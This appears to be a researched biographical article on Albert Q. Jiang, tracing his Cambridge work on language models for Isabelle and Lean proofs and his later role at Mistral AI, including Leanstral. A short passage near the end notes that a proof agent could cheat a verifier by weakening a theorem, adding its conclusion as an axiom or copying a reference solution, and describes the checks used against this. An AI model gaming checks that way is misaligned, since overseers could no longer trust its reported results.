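# Albert Q. Jiang: from a Cambridge doctorate in formal mathematics to Mistral AI

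## Education, supervisors and collaborators

Albert Qiaochu Jiang is a machine-learning researcher who trains language models to write mathematics that a computer can check. As of August 2026 he was Head of Formal Reasoning at Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, according to *Albert Qiaochu Jiang*, a speaker biography from the Danish engineering newspaper Ingeniøren. The biography also describes him as a "founding member" of the company. He came to Mistral AI from a Cambridge doctorate on language models and proof assistants, and two of his co-authors from those years, Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, were among the company's co-founders.

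### Proof assistants, hammers and the shortage of formal data

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is software in which a person or program writes a proof in a formal language and a small trusted core, the kernel, checks every step. The user states a theorem, and the assistant displays the goals that remain to be proved. Each step the user gives turns those goals into simpler ones, and the proof is complete when none remain. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), a position paper on AI for mathematics, argues for such systems because they verify reasoning and give automatic feedback. A language model can write a persuasive but wrong proof in English, and the error will go unnoticed until a mathematician reads it closely, whereas the kernel rejects a wrong formal proof at once. However, the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

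Isabelle and Lean are two of the best-known proof assistants. Lawrence Paulson began Isabelle at Cambridge in the 1980s. Its users mostly write in a declarative style, in which a line states a fact, much as a textbook would, and then gives its justification. Lean users more often issue commands, known as tactics, that act on the current goal. To prove a + b + c = c + a + b, a Lean user might tell the system to rewrite the goal with the commutative law, then with the associative law, until both sides match. The intermediate formulas appear on the screen but not in the script. Each system allows both styles, so the difference is mostly one of habit.

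Isabelle also has an unusually good hammer, a tool that lets a proof assistant use external automatic provers. Provers such as Vampire and Z3 search for proofs without human help, but many work in fragments of first-order logic, which are too narrow for much of the mathematics people want to formalize. When a user calls Sledgehammer, Isabelle's hammer, it collects hundreds of potentially relevant facts, translates them and the current goal into a format the provers can read, and runs the provers. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer picks out the facts used in the proof and rebuilds the argument inside Isabelle's kernel, so a bug in an external prover cannot let a false theorem through. Choosing the useful facts from a large library is called premise selection.

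*Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The human writes the outline: suppose √2 = a/b in lowest terms, so 2b² = a², so a is even, so b is even too, which is a contradiction. Sledgehammer justifies the individual lines. For "a is even", it returns two library facts, one about even powers and one about odd numbers.

Language models need examples to learn from, and formal examples are scarce. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) put the largest body of formal proofs, Isabelle's, at under 0.6 gigabytes, orders of magnitude less than the datasets common in computer vision or language processing. Much of it is in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online library with more than 200,000 theorems. Few people can write formal proofs and the work is slow, so researchers can't simply crowdsource them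 the way they crowdsourced labelled photographs for computer vision. Pairs of matching informal and formal text are rarer still. In *Multi-language Diversity Benefits Autoformalization*, Jiang, Li and Jamnik say this shortage has held back autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into formal mathematics.

Researchers often compare provers on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems stated in several proof assistants and split evenly into validation and test sets. An existing collection of mathematics problems supplied 260 of them, and 160 come from real high-school competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. The benchmark's makers wrote the other 68 at competition level. Scores in Isabelle and Lean are only loosely comparable, because the two systems offer different automation. The benchmark contained numerous errors. The *Draft, Sketch,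 and Prove* team corrected them in a public copy but tested on the original statements to keep comparisons with earlier work fair. In 2022, Sledgehammer on its own proved 10.4% of the test set. In 2026, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* reported saturating the benchmark.

### Engineering, computer science and inequalities

Jiang has a first-class BA in engineering from Cambridge and an MSc with distinction in computer science from Oxford, according to a University of Cambridge profile from the third year of Jiang's doctorate. The profile does not include the year of either degree.

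The earliest paper in the entry for Albert Q. Jiang in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, is *INT* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), from July 2020. *INT* addresses the data shortage by generating theorems. Yuhuai Wu and Jiang contributed equally, and their co-authors were Jimmy Ba and Roger Grosse. All four listed affiliations with the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the city. A Vector research grant supported Jiang, but the paper does not specify whether he was there as a student, a visitor or an employee.

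INT's generator starts from a trivial statement, such as a = a, and applies a chosen list of axioms one at a time. In the paper's worked example, associativity of addition produces a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c. Commutativity then changes the right-hand side to (b + a) + c. A third axiom weakens = to ≥, and a fourth adds d on the left and e on the right, which requires the assumption d ≥ e. The result is a small theorem that if d ≥ e, then a + (b + c) + d ≥ (b + a) + c + e. The generator records every step, so it also has the proof.

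The team also built a stripped-down proof assistant for the generator. Its trusted core has fewer than 200 lines, and it executed a typical step in 1.28 milliseconds, compared with 7.96 for HOL Light, an established proof assistant. That speed matters for methods that try many possible steps before choosing one.

Because the team controlled how the theorems were generated, they could test whether a prover trained on one kind of theorem could prove another. They trained neural networks to imitate the generated proofs, then tested six kinds of generalization, including to new orders of axioms, new combinations of axioms, and longer proofs. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, generalized poorly when the training data lacked variety. With 25 combinations of axioms in training, they proved 96.1% of theorems of the familiar kind but only 29.3% of theorems built from unseen combinations.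 Graph neural networks, which read a formula as a web of connected symbols, dropped less, from 79.1% to 47.5%. With 300 combinations in training, transformers did better on unseen ones, proving 91.3% of the theorems while graph networks proved 71.9%. Transformers therefore generalized better only with varied training data, which formal mathematics lacked. Adding a tree search to a graph network trained on seven-step proofs raised its average success rate from 69% to 90%.

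How far this carries over to real mathematics is less certain. Wu and colleagues warn that a hand-coded program might do well on INT and fail on real theorems, and they advise using the benchmark alongside real mathematical datasets. Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI did get an encouraging result when they used INT's generation method for their own prover. Adding 1% of synthetic theorems to its training led to 2.3% more completed proofs in Metamath, another proof assistant.

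### The Cambridge doctorate

Jiang's next project, with Wenda Li, Jesse Michael Han and Wu, was LISA ("Language models of ISAbelle proofs"), presented in 2021. According to Jiang's summary, the team built an environment in which a program can work with Isabelle incrementally, used it to extract 183,000 lemmas and theorems from Isabelle's standard library and the Archive of Formal Proofs, and trained language models on them. *Thor* and *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* both reused this environment.

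Jiang's thesis, *Language models for verifiable mathematical automation*, is dated 25 August 2024. Cambridge's repository lists Mateja Jamnik and Wenda Li as the advisors and a Peterhouse Graduate Studentship, from the Cambridge college, as the funding. The funding note in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* lists a second source for Jiang, the European Research Council grant ALEXANDRIA, which also supported Li.

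The thesis draws on six papers, according to Jiang's own list, which Omohundro (2024) forwarded to an AI safety mailing list in *Jiang's PhD thesis*. One evaluates language models as assistants to people doing mathematics. *Thor* and *Magnushammer* are about searching for proofs and premises, and two more are about autoformalization. The sixth, *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, turns an informal proof into a formal proof sketch, then uses an automatic prover to fill the gaps. Jiang left out other work, including the papers on the Mistral 7B and Mixtral models, either because it fell outside his PhD time or because he was "not good enough a writer" to fit it in.

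Jiang was working part-time at Mistral AI by the third year of his PhD. In a December 2024 post in *Thoughts* (Jiang, 2025), he wrote that he had recently defended his PhD and was now a full-time researcher there.

### Who brought what

Jamnik and Li co-wrote five of the six thesis papers, all but *Magnushammer*. Jamnik supervised the PhD. The *CV* of Dos Santos, a later doctoral student of Jamnik's, lists Jamnik as Professor of Artificial Intelligence at Cambridge. Li had long experience with Isabelle and, before the doctoral papers, had led the work on IsarStep, a collection of 143,000 theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs that Wu and colleagues described in 2020 as the largest dataset of human formal reasoning. *Thor* adapts its square-root-of-2 proof from one in Li's earlier work, and Li and Jiang wrote the final prompts for *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* together. Li had moved to the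 University of Edinburgh by the time of the 2024 autoformalization paper.

Wu's collaboration with Jiang goes back furthest, to INT and LISA. Wu, by then at Google Research and Stanford, went on to co-write five of the thesis papers. The Google connection helped with *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, for which Jin Peng Zhou, at Cornell and Google Research, produced the informal proofs that came from Minerva, Google's language model for mathematical text, in versions of up to 540 billion parameters.

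Christian Szegedy contributed a research direction. In a 2020 position paper, he argued that neural networks should obtain formal mathematics from informal sources, which would open the large body of ordinary mathematical writing to formal methods. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) tried the idea with general-purpose language models. Wu was the first author and Szegedy the last, and Jiang, Li and Jamnik were co-authors. Szegedy also co-wrote *Magnushammer* and commented on an early draft of *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*.

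The Polish collaboration centred on Piotr Miłoś, then at the Polish Academy of Sciences. He, Szymon Tworkowski and Konrad Czechowski of the University of Warsaw, and Tomasz Odrzygóźdź of the research centre IDEAS NCBR were four of *Thor*'s eight authors. *Thor* does not list their individual contributions, but the joint papers suggest a shared interest in premise selection. *Thor* uses Sledgehammer for this, while *Magnushammer*, whose first author was Maciej Mikuła, trains a transformer for the same task. In 2024 Miłoś and Jiang also worked on turning language models into embedding models, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that a program can find related ones quickly.

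*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* records who did what. Jiang came up with the idea of using proof sketches and ran the experiments. Sean Welleck, then at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, built the first version of the pipeline and wrote the initial prompts. Lample and Wu directed the project, and Lample suggested copying pieces of the informal proof into the formal sketch as comments to keep the two aligned. Lacroix worked on the dataset and the writing. Welleck and Jiang have since published together on Llemma, an open language model for mathematics, and in 2025 on premise selection for a Lean hammer. The team had chosen Isabelle in 2022 partly because its Sledgehammer tool was ahead of the tools in other proof assistants, and the 2025 paper goes some way towards giving Lean users the same help.

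That October 2022 paper lists Jiang at both Meta AI and Cambridge, with Lacroix and Lample at Meta AI. It does not specify what Jiang's position at Meta was, and its funding note for him mentions only the European grant and the Peterhouse studentship. Lample had experience with proof search on a scale that few university groups could pay for. His HyperTree Proof Search, a system for Lean from the same year, had solved 41.0% of the miniF2F test set. Jiang later recalled in *Thoughts* that training it had taken 400 graphics processors two weeks, plus a dedicated cluster to run Lean. Lacroix and Lample left Meta to co-found Mistral AI within months of the joint paper.

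A 2025 University of Cambridge profile lists Jiang as a Visiting Research Fellow who leads Mistral AI's reasoning team and helps to supervise in the computer science department. His 2024 list already included a paper by Guillem Tarrach, a master's student, on autoformalizing more detailed proofs, and another by Andy Lo, an engineering student. By October 2024, Lo had also co-authored Mistral AI's paper on its Pixtral model.

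## How the doctoral systems find and translate proofs

Jiang's thesis, *Language models for verifiable mathematical automation*, is about how language models can automate mathematical reasoning in a way that people can trust. In Jiang's approach, language models do the jobs they are good at, and other software does or checks the rest. The thesis first evaluates the models' strengths and weaknesses and then presents the systems. This order is logical rather than chronological, since Thor dates from 2022 and the first version of the evaluation from 2023.

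### What mathematicians found when they used chatbots

*Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked volunteers to prove undergraduate theorems with a language model as assistant. The team took 54 problems, nine from each of six topics, from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs. Each volunteer chose a topic and worked on a different problem with each of three OpenAI models (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4), without knowing which was which. After up to 20 exchanges on a problem, the volunteer scored every response from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness. The volunteers ranged from undergraduates to professors and produced 25 entries and 261 exchanges. The team stored no identifiers, so the entries may come from fewer than 25 people.

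Volunteers most often preferred GPT-4. Their scores for correctness and helpfulness were strongly correlated (0.83), with some exceptions. One response had several critical errors but scored 4 for helpfulness because it outlined a correct proof and named a theorem the proof could use. Some volunteers who had doubted that they could solve a problem themselves gave wrong answers full marks for correctness. In *New open-source platform allows users to evaluate performance of AI-powered chatbots*, the science writer Sarah Collins (2024) quotes Jiang's advice that users "should always pay attention to the output and verify it themselves".

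Three experts also questioned GPT-4 at length. William Hart, a number theorist, asked it to show that 3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + ⋯))). It kept treating the expression under each root as the same one, and it made algebraic and numerical errors even after a hint. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, asked for examples of mathematical objects with given properties. GPT-4 tended to name an object and then justify it, often with obvious flaws, whereas a mathematician would first have worked out what the object had to look like. Wenda Li was more positive, finding that GPT-4 reliably retrieved definitions and recognized that one derivation in probability theory broke down for a negative value of a variable.

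The sample was small and the models are now old, so the algebra failures are weak evidence about current systems. In his thesis, Jiang concluded from the study that language models memorize a great deal and handle flexible input and output, but are weak at complex reasoning and algebraic manipulation.

### Thor: learning when to call the hammer

LISA, the 2021 system, relies on a language model alone to propose proof steps. The model generates a step from the current goals, Isabelle runs it, and the model generates the next step from the goals that remain. Because many proposed steps fail, the program keeps a queue of partial proofs and extends the one whose steps the model assigns the highest probability.

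This works badly when a step has to cite facts from the library. While building Thor, Jiang and colleagues found that 28.2% of the model's steps that cited no facts advanced the proof, compared with only 1.9% of those that cited some. The library is too large for a model to memorize. Listing candidates in the prompt doesn't help much either, since 300 facts with their definitions can run well past 10,000 characters, more than standard models of the time could read.

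Thor leaves the choice of facts to Sledgehammer, which is good at it. The only change is in the training data. For example, the proof that √2 is irrational includes the claim that a is even. Sledgehammer justifies this claim with a line containing a call to smt, one of Isabelle's proof methods, and the names of two library facts. An ordinary model would train on that line and have to learn to reproduce the names. In Thor's training data, a single special token replaces the whole justification. From many such examples, the model learns to predict where Sledgehammer is likely to succeed. When the model emits the token during a proof, the program runs Sledgehammer on the current goal.

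The team could prepare this data without running Sledgehammer on every step in the library, which they estimated would take about 7,400 processor hours for a year's worth of new proofs. Three Isabelle proof methods, including smt, appear only in steps that Sledgehammer generated, so a keyword search finds those steps.

The team tested Thor on PISA, the LISA project's dataset of Isabelle proofs. They drew 3,000 theorems at random from the part of the Archive of Formal Proofs they had kept out of training.

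| Method | Share of PISA test theorems proved |
|---|---|
| LISA | 33.2% |
| Sledgehammer alone | 25.7% |
| Thor's language model alone | 39.0% |
| Language model and Sledgehammer, results pooled | 48.8% |
| Thor | 57.0% |

Thor proved 57.0% of the theorems, while the language model and Sledgehammer, run separately, proved 48.8% between them. At least 8.2% of the theorems were therefore proved only when the two worked on the same proof. One of these theorems is that deleting the largest element of a weight-balanced tree, a data structure, reduces its size by one. The language model chose an induction and simplified the resulting cases, and Sledgehammer proved a case that remained.

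In a variant, the team trained the model on the original justifications, so it also learned to choose facts, and called Sledgehammer whenever one of the three keywords appeared. This version proved 55.4%. The gap is small but consistent with the team's expectation that training a model to choose facts would be wasteful if it never had to choose them.

Sledgehammer made its first selection of facts with hand-written rules and older machine learning. In *Magnushammer*, Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to choose the facts instead. It first turns the goal and all available facts, typically 30,000 to 50,000, into lists of numbers and keeps the 1,024 facts closest to the goal. It then reranks these by processing each one together with the goal, which is slower but more accurate. Isabelle's own proof methods try the top-ranked facts, without external provers. Magnushammer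 proved 59.5% of PISA problems in a single step, compared with 38.3% for Sledgehammer. (Sledgehammer scored 25.7% in the Thor experiments, so the two papers' single-step scores aren't directly comparable.) Replacing Sledgehammer with Magnushammer in Thor raised Thor's score from 57.0% to 71.0%.

### Translating statements

Thor needs a formal statement to start from, and most mathematics exists only in ordinary language. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose model could translate statements into formal language without special training. They used few-shot prompting, giving Codex, OpenAI's model for computer code, a few examples of English statements with their Isabelle versions, followed by a new English statement to translate.

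Codex was trained on very little Isabelle. The entire Archive of Formal Proofs, if included, would have made up at most 0.18% of its training data. Codex still translated some statements that take thought to formalize. One Olympiad problem asks for a proof that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex correctly wrote this as a theorem that assumes such a function exists and has a contradiction as its conclusion.

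The team checked 150 translations of competition problems by hand and found 38 (25.3%) perfect. The most common failure, with 46 cases, was a mismatch between an informal concept and Isabelle's version of it. For example, Codex often failed to connect "the greatest possible value" with Isabelle's maximum function. In another test, it translated "linear function" into an Isabelle term that doesn't exist. When the team added a related example about a line to the prompt, Codex got the statement right. Misapplied functions accounted for 35 cases, and missing or inconsistent assumptions for 26. Some translations failed in more than one way.

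A success rate of one in four is too low for unattended translation, but the team could still use the translations to train Thor. Codex translated 3,908 problems, of which 3,363 were valid Isabelle. Thor proved 782 of these. The team added the proofs to Thor's training data and retrained it, and on the next attempt it proved 1,011. They then retrained it once more. This method, called expert iteration, can tolerate bad translations because Thor can still learn from a correct proof of a mistranslated statement.

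After the two rounds, Thor proved 35.2% of the miniF2F test set. The paper's abstract reports this as a rise from 29.6%, the best earlier score, set by a different team's prover. Thor itself had scored 29.9% before it was retrained on the translated problems, so the retraining added 5.3 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues also tried the reverse, translating from Isabelle into English, and judged 29 of 38 translations more or less correct. This direction is easier partly because a formal statement has to spell everything out. A textbook can say that two roots of x² − 3x + 2 = 0 add up to 3 and leave the reader to assume that the roots are different, but the formal version must state this. A translator working into Isabelle therefore has to supply a detail that it could leave out in English.

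In *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization*, Jiang, Li and Jamnik (2023) built a training set called MMA. They had GPT-4 translate 244,000 Isabelle statements and 88,000 Lean statements into English, at a cost of about $3,500. They then reversed each pair, so that the input was English and the output was a formal statement that people had already written and checked. The English translations contain errors. For example, GPT-4 took the Isabelle type "eint" to be the integers with both positive and negative infinity added, but the type adds only positive infinity.

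The three researchers then trained copies of LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta, for the same number of steps on the Isabelle pairs, the Lean pairs or both. Two expert users of proof assistants rated the translations of 100 benchmark problems without knowing which model had produced them. Without this training, the model produced nothing usable. The models trained on one language produced translations that needed little or no correction for 6–11% of the problems. The jointly trained model reached 16% in Isabelle and 18% in Lean, despite training on less of each language. This suggests that training on one formal language helps with the other, although with 100 problems per model the difference is only five to twelve problems.

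A Stanford group later questioned whether such a large and varied dataset was necessary. In *Lean-ing on Quality*, Chan, Souliman and colleagues (2025) wrote a more careful prompt with six worked examples and used GPT-4 to make 348 pairs, containing less than 1/150 as much text as MMA. A model trained on those pairs predicted the formal statements in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises, better than one trained on MMA (a loss of 3.12 against 3.88, where lower is better). The result is suggestive at most, because the group used GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, and measured how well it predicted the reference text rather than whether its own translations were right.

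### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

Translating a whole proof is harder than translating a statement, because informal proofs skip steps and Isabelle accepts no gaps. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Jiang and colleagues translated only the outline and used an automatic prover to fill the gaps. One of their examples is the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a.

1. **Draft.** A person or a language model writes an ordinary proof. Here it is enough to show that 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1. The square (a − 5/28)² equals a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)², and a square is never negative. Multiplying by 28 gives 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28, and since 25/28 is less than 1, the claim follows.
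2. **Sketch.** Codex turns the draft into an Isabelle outline, guided by three examples in its prompt. The outline states the goal 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1, then five intermediate claims that lead to it: the expanded square, the fact that it is not negative, the result of multiplying by 28, and two lines that simplify 28(5/28)² to 25/28. Each claim has a placeholder where its justification should go. Codex also copies the matching sentences of the draft into the outline as comments.
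3. **Prove.** An automatic prover tries to fill every placeholder. It runs 11 simple Isabelle tactics and calls Sledgehammer if they fail. If it fills them all, Isabelle checks the complete proof. If even one stays open, the attempt fails.

The team allowed 100 sketches per problem and tested the method on miniF2F, which later systems have saturated. They also tested it with one component removed at a time.

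| Set-up | Share of miniF2F test set proved |
|---|---|
| Automatic prover alone | 20.9% |
| Full method, drafts by people | 39.3% |
| Full method, drafts by the largest Minerva model | 38.9% |
| Drafts by people, no comments in the sketch | 36.5% |
| No draft: Codex writes the sketch from the statement | 34.0% |
| No automatic prover: Codex writes the complete proof | 30.3% |

Outlines nearly doubled the prover's score, and it made little difference whether a person or Minerva had written the drafts. The score fell most when Codex had to write out every detail itself, which is consistent with the division of labour in Thor. The drafts contributed less than the outlines did, since the system still scored 34.0% without drafts, and about 13 of the 18 points gained therefore came from having Codex write an outline.

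Model-written drafts had the advantage of variety, since each problem had one human proof but 100 different drafts from Minerva. When the team doubled the number of sketches to 200 per problem, Minerva's drafts led to proofs of 209 of the 488 problems in the full benchmark, compared with 203 for the human proofs. One of Minerva's drafts also led to a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is always in lowest terms, a 1959 Olympiad problem that the system had failed to prove from the human solution. The team guessed that the human proof left gaps too wide for the automatic prover.

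### Whether the translation is faithful

A formal proof can pass Isabelle's check even when the draft behind it is wrong. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* examined 50 of Minerva's drafts that had led to valid formal proofs. Of these, 29 were entirely correct, 16 had a clear error, and 5 were nonsense that restated the conclusion. In 13 of the 21 flawed cases, the automatic prover had found the proof more or less by itself. In the other 8, Codex had skipped or corrected the mistakes when it wrote the sketch.

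The benchmark scores did not depend on machine-translated statements, because people had written miniF2F's formal statements in advance and the system only had to prove them. When a machine translates the statement as well, Isabelle's kernel cannot catch a mistranslation, because it cannot compare the formal statement with the original English.

One exercise in the MMA experiments begins "Let p be an odd prime" and asks for a test of whether a number a is a primitive root modulo p. The jointly trained model turned the opening words into the name of the lemma and left out the assumptions that p is odd and prime. The resulting statement is false (p = 4 and a = 2 is a counterexample), so a prover would get stuck on it. A mistranslation that happens to be true is more dangerous, because Isabelle can accept a proof that has no bearing on the original problem. This happens, for instance, when a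 translation includes assumptions that contradict one another, since every conclusion follows from them.

*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025), a review of 81 papers, distinguishes the standard for what counts as the same meaning from a test that a computer can run to approximate it. The simplest such test is whether the proof assistant accepts the statement, but the MMA results show that this can be misleading. On the miniF2F problems, Isabelle accepted 36% of the Isabelle-only model's Isabelle statements and 24% of the jointly trained model's, yet the experts found more of the joint model's translations usable. This is partly because Isabelle accepts statements whose variables have no declared type, and the Isabelle-only model produced many of those.

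Two stricter, indirect tests of a translation are whether training on it improves a prover, and whether its statement can be proved and helps prove other theorems. Both require an automatic prover, which takes substantial resources to set up, and a wrong translation can pass either. Jiang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that there was no easy and reliable way to judge translations automatically. They relied on the two experts instead, and said that with more resources they would have had people inspect every translation.

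## Work at Mistral AI, from Mistral 7B to Leanstral

Much of Jiang's doctoral work relied on models that other companies controlled. Codex was available only through OpenAI's servers, and Google never released Minerva. On 18 December 2023, Jiang wrote that he had joined Mistral AI because he liked the company and its people, and because he disliked "the choice between subpar open models and api calls" in his research. He wanted to make open models as good as the best closed ones.

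### From part-time work to Head of Formal Reasoning

Arthur Mensch, Lample and Lacroix founded Mistral AI in April 2023, and the first employee started on 5 June, according to Mistral AI's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*. Jiang is therefore not a co-founder. His speaker biography calls him a "founding member", a looser term that start-ups often use for early staff. The term fits the dates, since he was an author of the company's first model paper that October, while still a doctoral student. A University of Cambridge profile from the third year of his doctorate lists the job as part-time.

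By 10 December 2024 Jiang was working full-time and had moved from proof assistants to reasoning in ordinary language, a change he defended in a post that day. In 2025 a newer University of Cambridge profile listed him as leader of Mistral AI's reasoning team and a visiting research fellow at the university. On 29 September 2025 he announced a new formal mathematics team at the company. According to Ingeniøren, his title in August 2026 was Head of Formal Reasoning.

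### Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Magistral

*Mistral 7B* (October 2023) describes a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model combines two existing techniques that reduce the memory and computation needed to run it. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several parts of the model share stored information about the text so far. With sliding-window attention, each layer uses only the previous 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), but information from further back can still reach it through earlier layers. The model outperformed Meta's Llama 2 13B, which is nearly twice its size, on every benchmark the team tried.

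*Mixtral of Experts* (January 2024) presented a language model in which eight parallel blocks, called experts, replace one of the main blocks in each layer. For each token, a small network called a router picks two of the eight. The model has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion on any one token, so it needs far less computation than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters. It matched or beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks. Leanstral later used the same kind of design, a sparse mixture of experts.

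*Magistral* (June 2025) introduced Mistral AI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Mistral AI used its own software to train Magistral Medium from its general model, Mistral Medium 3, by reinforcement learning alone. Some developers had instead trained their reasoning models on the written-out reasoning of an existing one. The team found a simple way to control which language the model reasons in. Training on text alone did not harm the model's handling of images, and in some cases improved it.

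The first two papers, Mistral 7B and Mixtral, order their authors alphabetically by first name, so Albert Jiang is listed first on both. Researchers usually cite them as "Jiang et al.", which can give the impression that he led them. dblp lists 18 authors for Mistral 7B and 26 for Mixtral. Pixtral 12B orders its authors by surname, and Jiang is fourteenth.

Magistral's author list runs alphabetically by first name through 19 people, from Abhinav Rastogi to Yihan Wang, then starts again at A with a much longer group. Jiang is in the first group. The list for Voxtral, an audio model from the following month, has the same pattern, but he is in the second group. The most likely explanation is that the people in the first group did most of the work. If so, Jiang was one of 19 people central to Magistral. His Ingeniøren biography lists "sparse pretraining" and large-scale reinforcement learning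 among the areas where he drove innovations. That would fit work on Mixtral and Magistral, but the biography does not tie him to a particular model.

Jiang also kept publishing with university groups. For *Llemma* (October 2023), Zhangir Azerbayev, Hailey Schoelkopf and colleagues, including Jiang, further trained Code Llama, Meta's open model for code, on mathematical text and code. Llemma was an open counterpart to Minerva that could also attempt formal proofs. In June 2025 Thomas Zhu, Joshua Clune, Jeremy Avigad, Jiang and Welleck published a paper on a Lean hammer. They trained a transformer to select facts from both Lean's library and the user's own project, then passed those facts to automatic proof tools, much as Magnushammer had done for Isabelle. Jiang's other papers from these years include one on extracting a structured map of a subject's concepts from text (2024) and one on how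 people and language models judge whether a mathematics problem is interesting (November 2025).

### The formal mathematics team

Jiang announced the team in a job advertisement on the Lean community's chat server, *AI for formal math researcher at Mistral AI* (Jiang, 2025). The goal was a single model that would work as a prover, an autoformalizer and a proof-writing agent, whereas Thor and the MMA translation models had been separate systems in his doctorate. The other members were Simon Sorg, Jason Rute and Maxime Darrin, the last two of whom had been in the first group of Magistral authors. A colleague's version of the advertisement, posted on the forum for the Rocq proof assistant, also lists support from Guillaume Lample.

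The advertisement offered "hundreds of GPUs per capita" and the reinforcement-learning software behind Magistral. With only 200 GPUs each, the four named researchers would have had twice as many as Lample's HyperTree Proof Search used in 2022. Jiang had complained in his December 2023 post that academics still struggled to run the previous year's state-of-the-art proof search.

### Leanstral: the model and its training

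Mistral AI released Leanstral on 16 March 2026 and an improved version, Leanstral 1.5, at the start of July. In the first announcement, the company called Leanstral the first open-source code agent designed for Lean 4, the current generation of Lean. A code agent can open and edit files, run commands and read the resulting error messages. The company wanted Leanstral to handle not only isolated competition problems but also real projects, where a proof may depend on definitions and lemmas in many files.

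The March model had 119 billion parameters and used 6.5 billion per token, according to Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026). Version 1.5 is the same size and, like Mixtral, uses only some of its experts for each token. It uses four of 128, according to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*. It therefore uses only about 5% of its parameters at a time, compared with 28% in Mixtral, which is a large part of why it is cheap to run.

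Anyone can download both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Mistral AI hosted them only briefly. According to its *Changelog*, the company scheduled the hosted Leanstral 1.5 for retirement on 30 September 2026, and the entries up to 22 October list no successor.

In one of the company's March examples, a user of the Proof Assistants Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, had a script that stopped compiling under a new Lean release, which was too recent to be in Leanstral's training data. The script used the keyword `def` to define a new name for lists of true-or-false values. Lean's rewrite tactic did not expand the definition, so it could not find the pattern it was meant to replace. Leanstral reproduced the failure, found the cause and proposed changing `def` to `abbrev`, which makes the new name interchangeable with the old one.

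Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 in three stages. It first continued the model's general training (mid-training), then trained it on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), and finally used reinforcement learning in two environments, with an algorithm called CISPO.

In the first, the model receives a theorem statement and must prove or disprove it. It submits a proof, the Lean compiler returns any errors, and the model tries again until a proof compiles or its budget runs out. Allowing disproofs makes sense when some statements may be false, as with the primitive-root exercise that the MMA model mistranslated.

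The second environment is closer to a programmer's job. The model works in a directory of files with a command line and Lean's language server, which shows the current goal and any errors during editing. Its tasks include finishing partial proofs and writing the lemmas they need. A task can run well past the 256,000 tokens the model can read at once. When the text gets too long, the system compacts it and the model continues from the shorter version.

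An agent that can edit files could cheat, for example by weakening the theorem or adding its conclusion as an axiom. Mistral AI therefore ran finished work in this environment through its own version of SafeVerify, which compares the submitted statements with a list of target theorems and rejects proofs that rely on unauthorized axioms.

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) points out that an agent can change the intended statement or copy a reference solution and still pass Lean's check. In March, Mistral AI had described Lean as "a perfect verifier", which is too strong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recommends further tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. It also notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false theorem pass.

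### Competition problems and their cost

Leanstral 1.5 proved every problem in both halves of miniF2F. Since that benchmark can no longer separate the best provers, PutnamBench is more useful. It has 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, where the median score is often zero. Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 of them (87%) at about $4 per problem.

The result depends heavily on how long the model is allowed to work. Mistral AI gave it eight attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any succeeded.

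| Token budget per attempt | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
| 4 million | 587 |

Each doubling of the token budget let the model solve roughly 100 more problems, up to a budget of 1 million tokens. Beyond that, each doubling added about 47, partly because fewer unsolved problems were left. At the largest setting, the model could write up to 32 million tokens on a single problem across its eight attempts.

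Seed-Prover 1.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had solved seven fewer problems in its high-effort setting, which allows ten days on an Nvidia H20 processor for each problem. Mistral AI estimated the cost at $300 or more per problem. Leanstral 1.5 also set new records on two abstract algebra benchmarks, solving 87% of the graduate-level FATE-H and 34% of the PhD-level FATE-X.

Some provers ranked higher on PutnamBench, but some of them had informal proofs to guide them, and others cost far more to run. Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover had solved 668 of the 672 problems by January 2026, at about $68 each, according to the company's *Aleph prover* (2026). By 25 August it had solved all 672. The company first limited spending to $100 per problem, then raised the limit for the problems that remained. The proofs cost about $74 on average, and the most expensive cost $1,468.74.

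Aleph also had access to the original English problems, while Leanstral worked from formal statements. This helped Aleph find 28 formal statements that did not match the English, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all the corrections. People had translated these problems carefully by hand, but about 4% of the translations were wrong.

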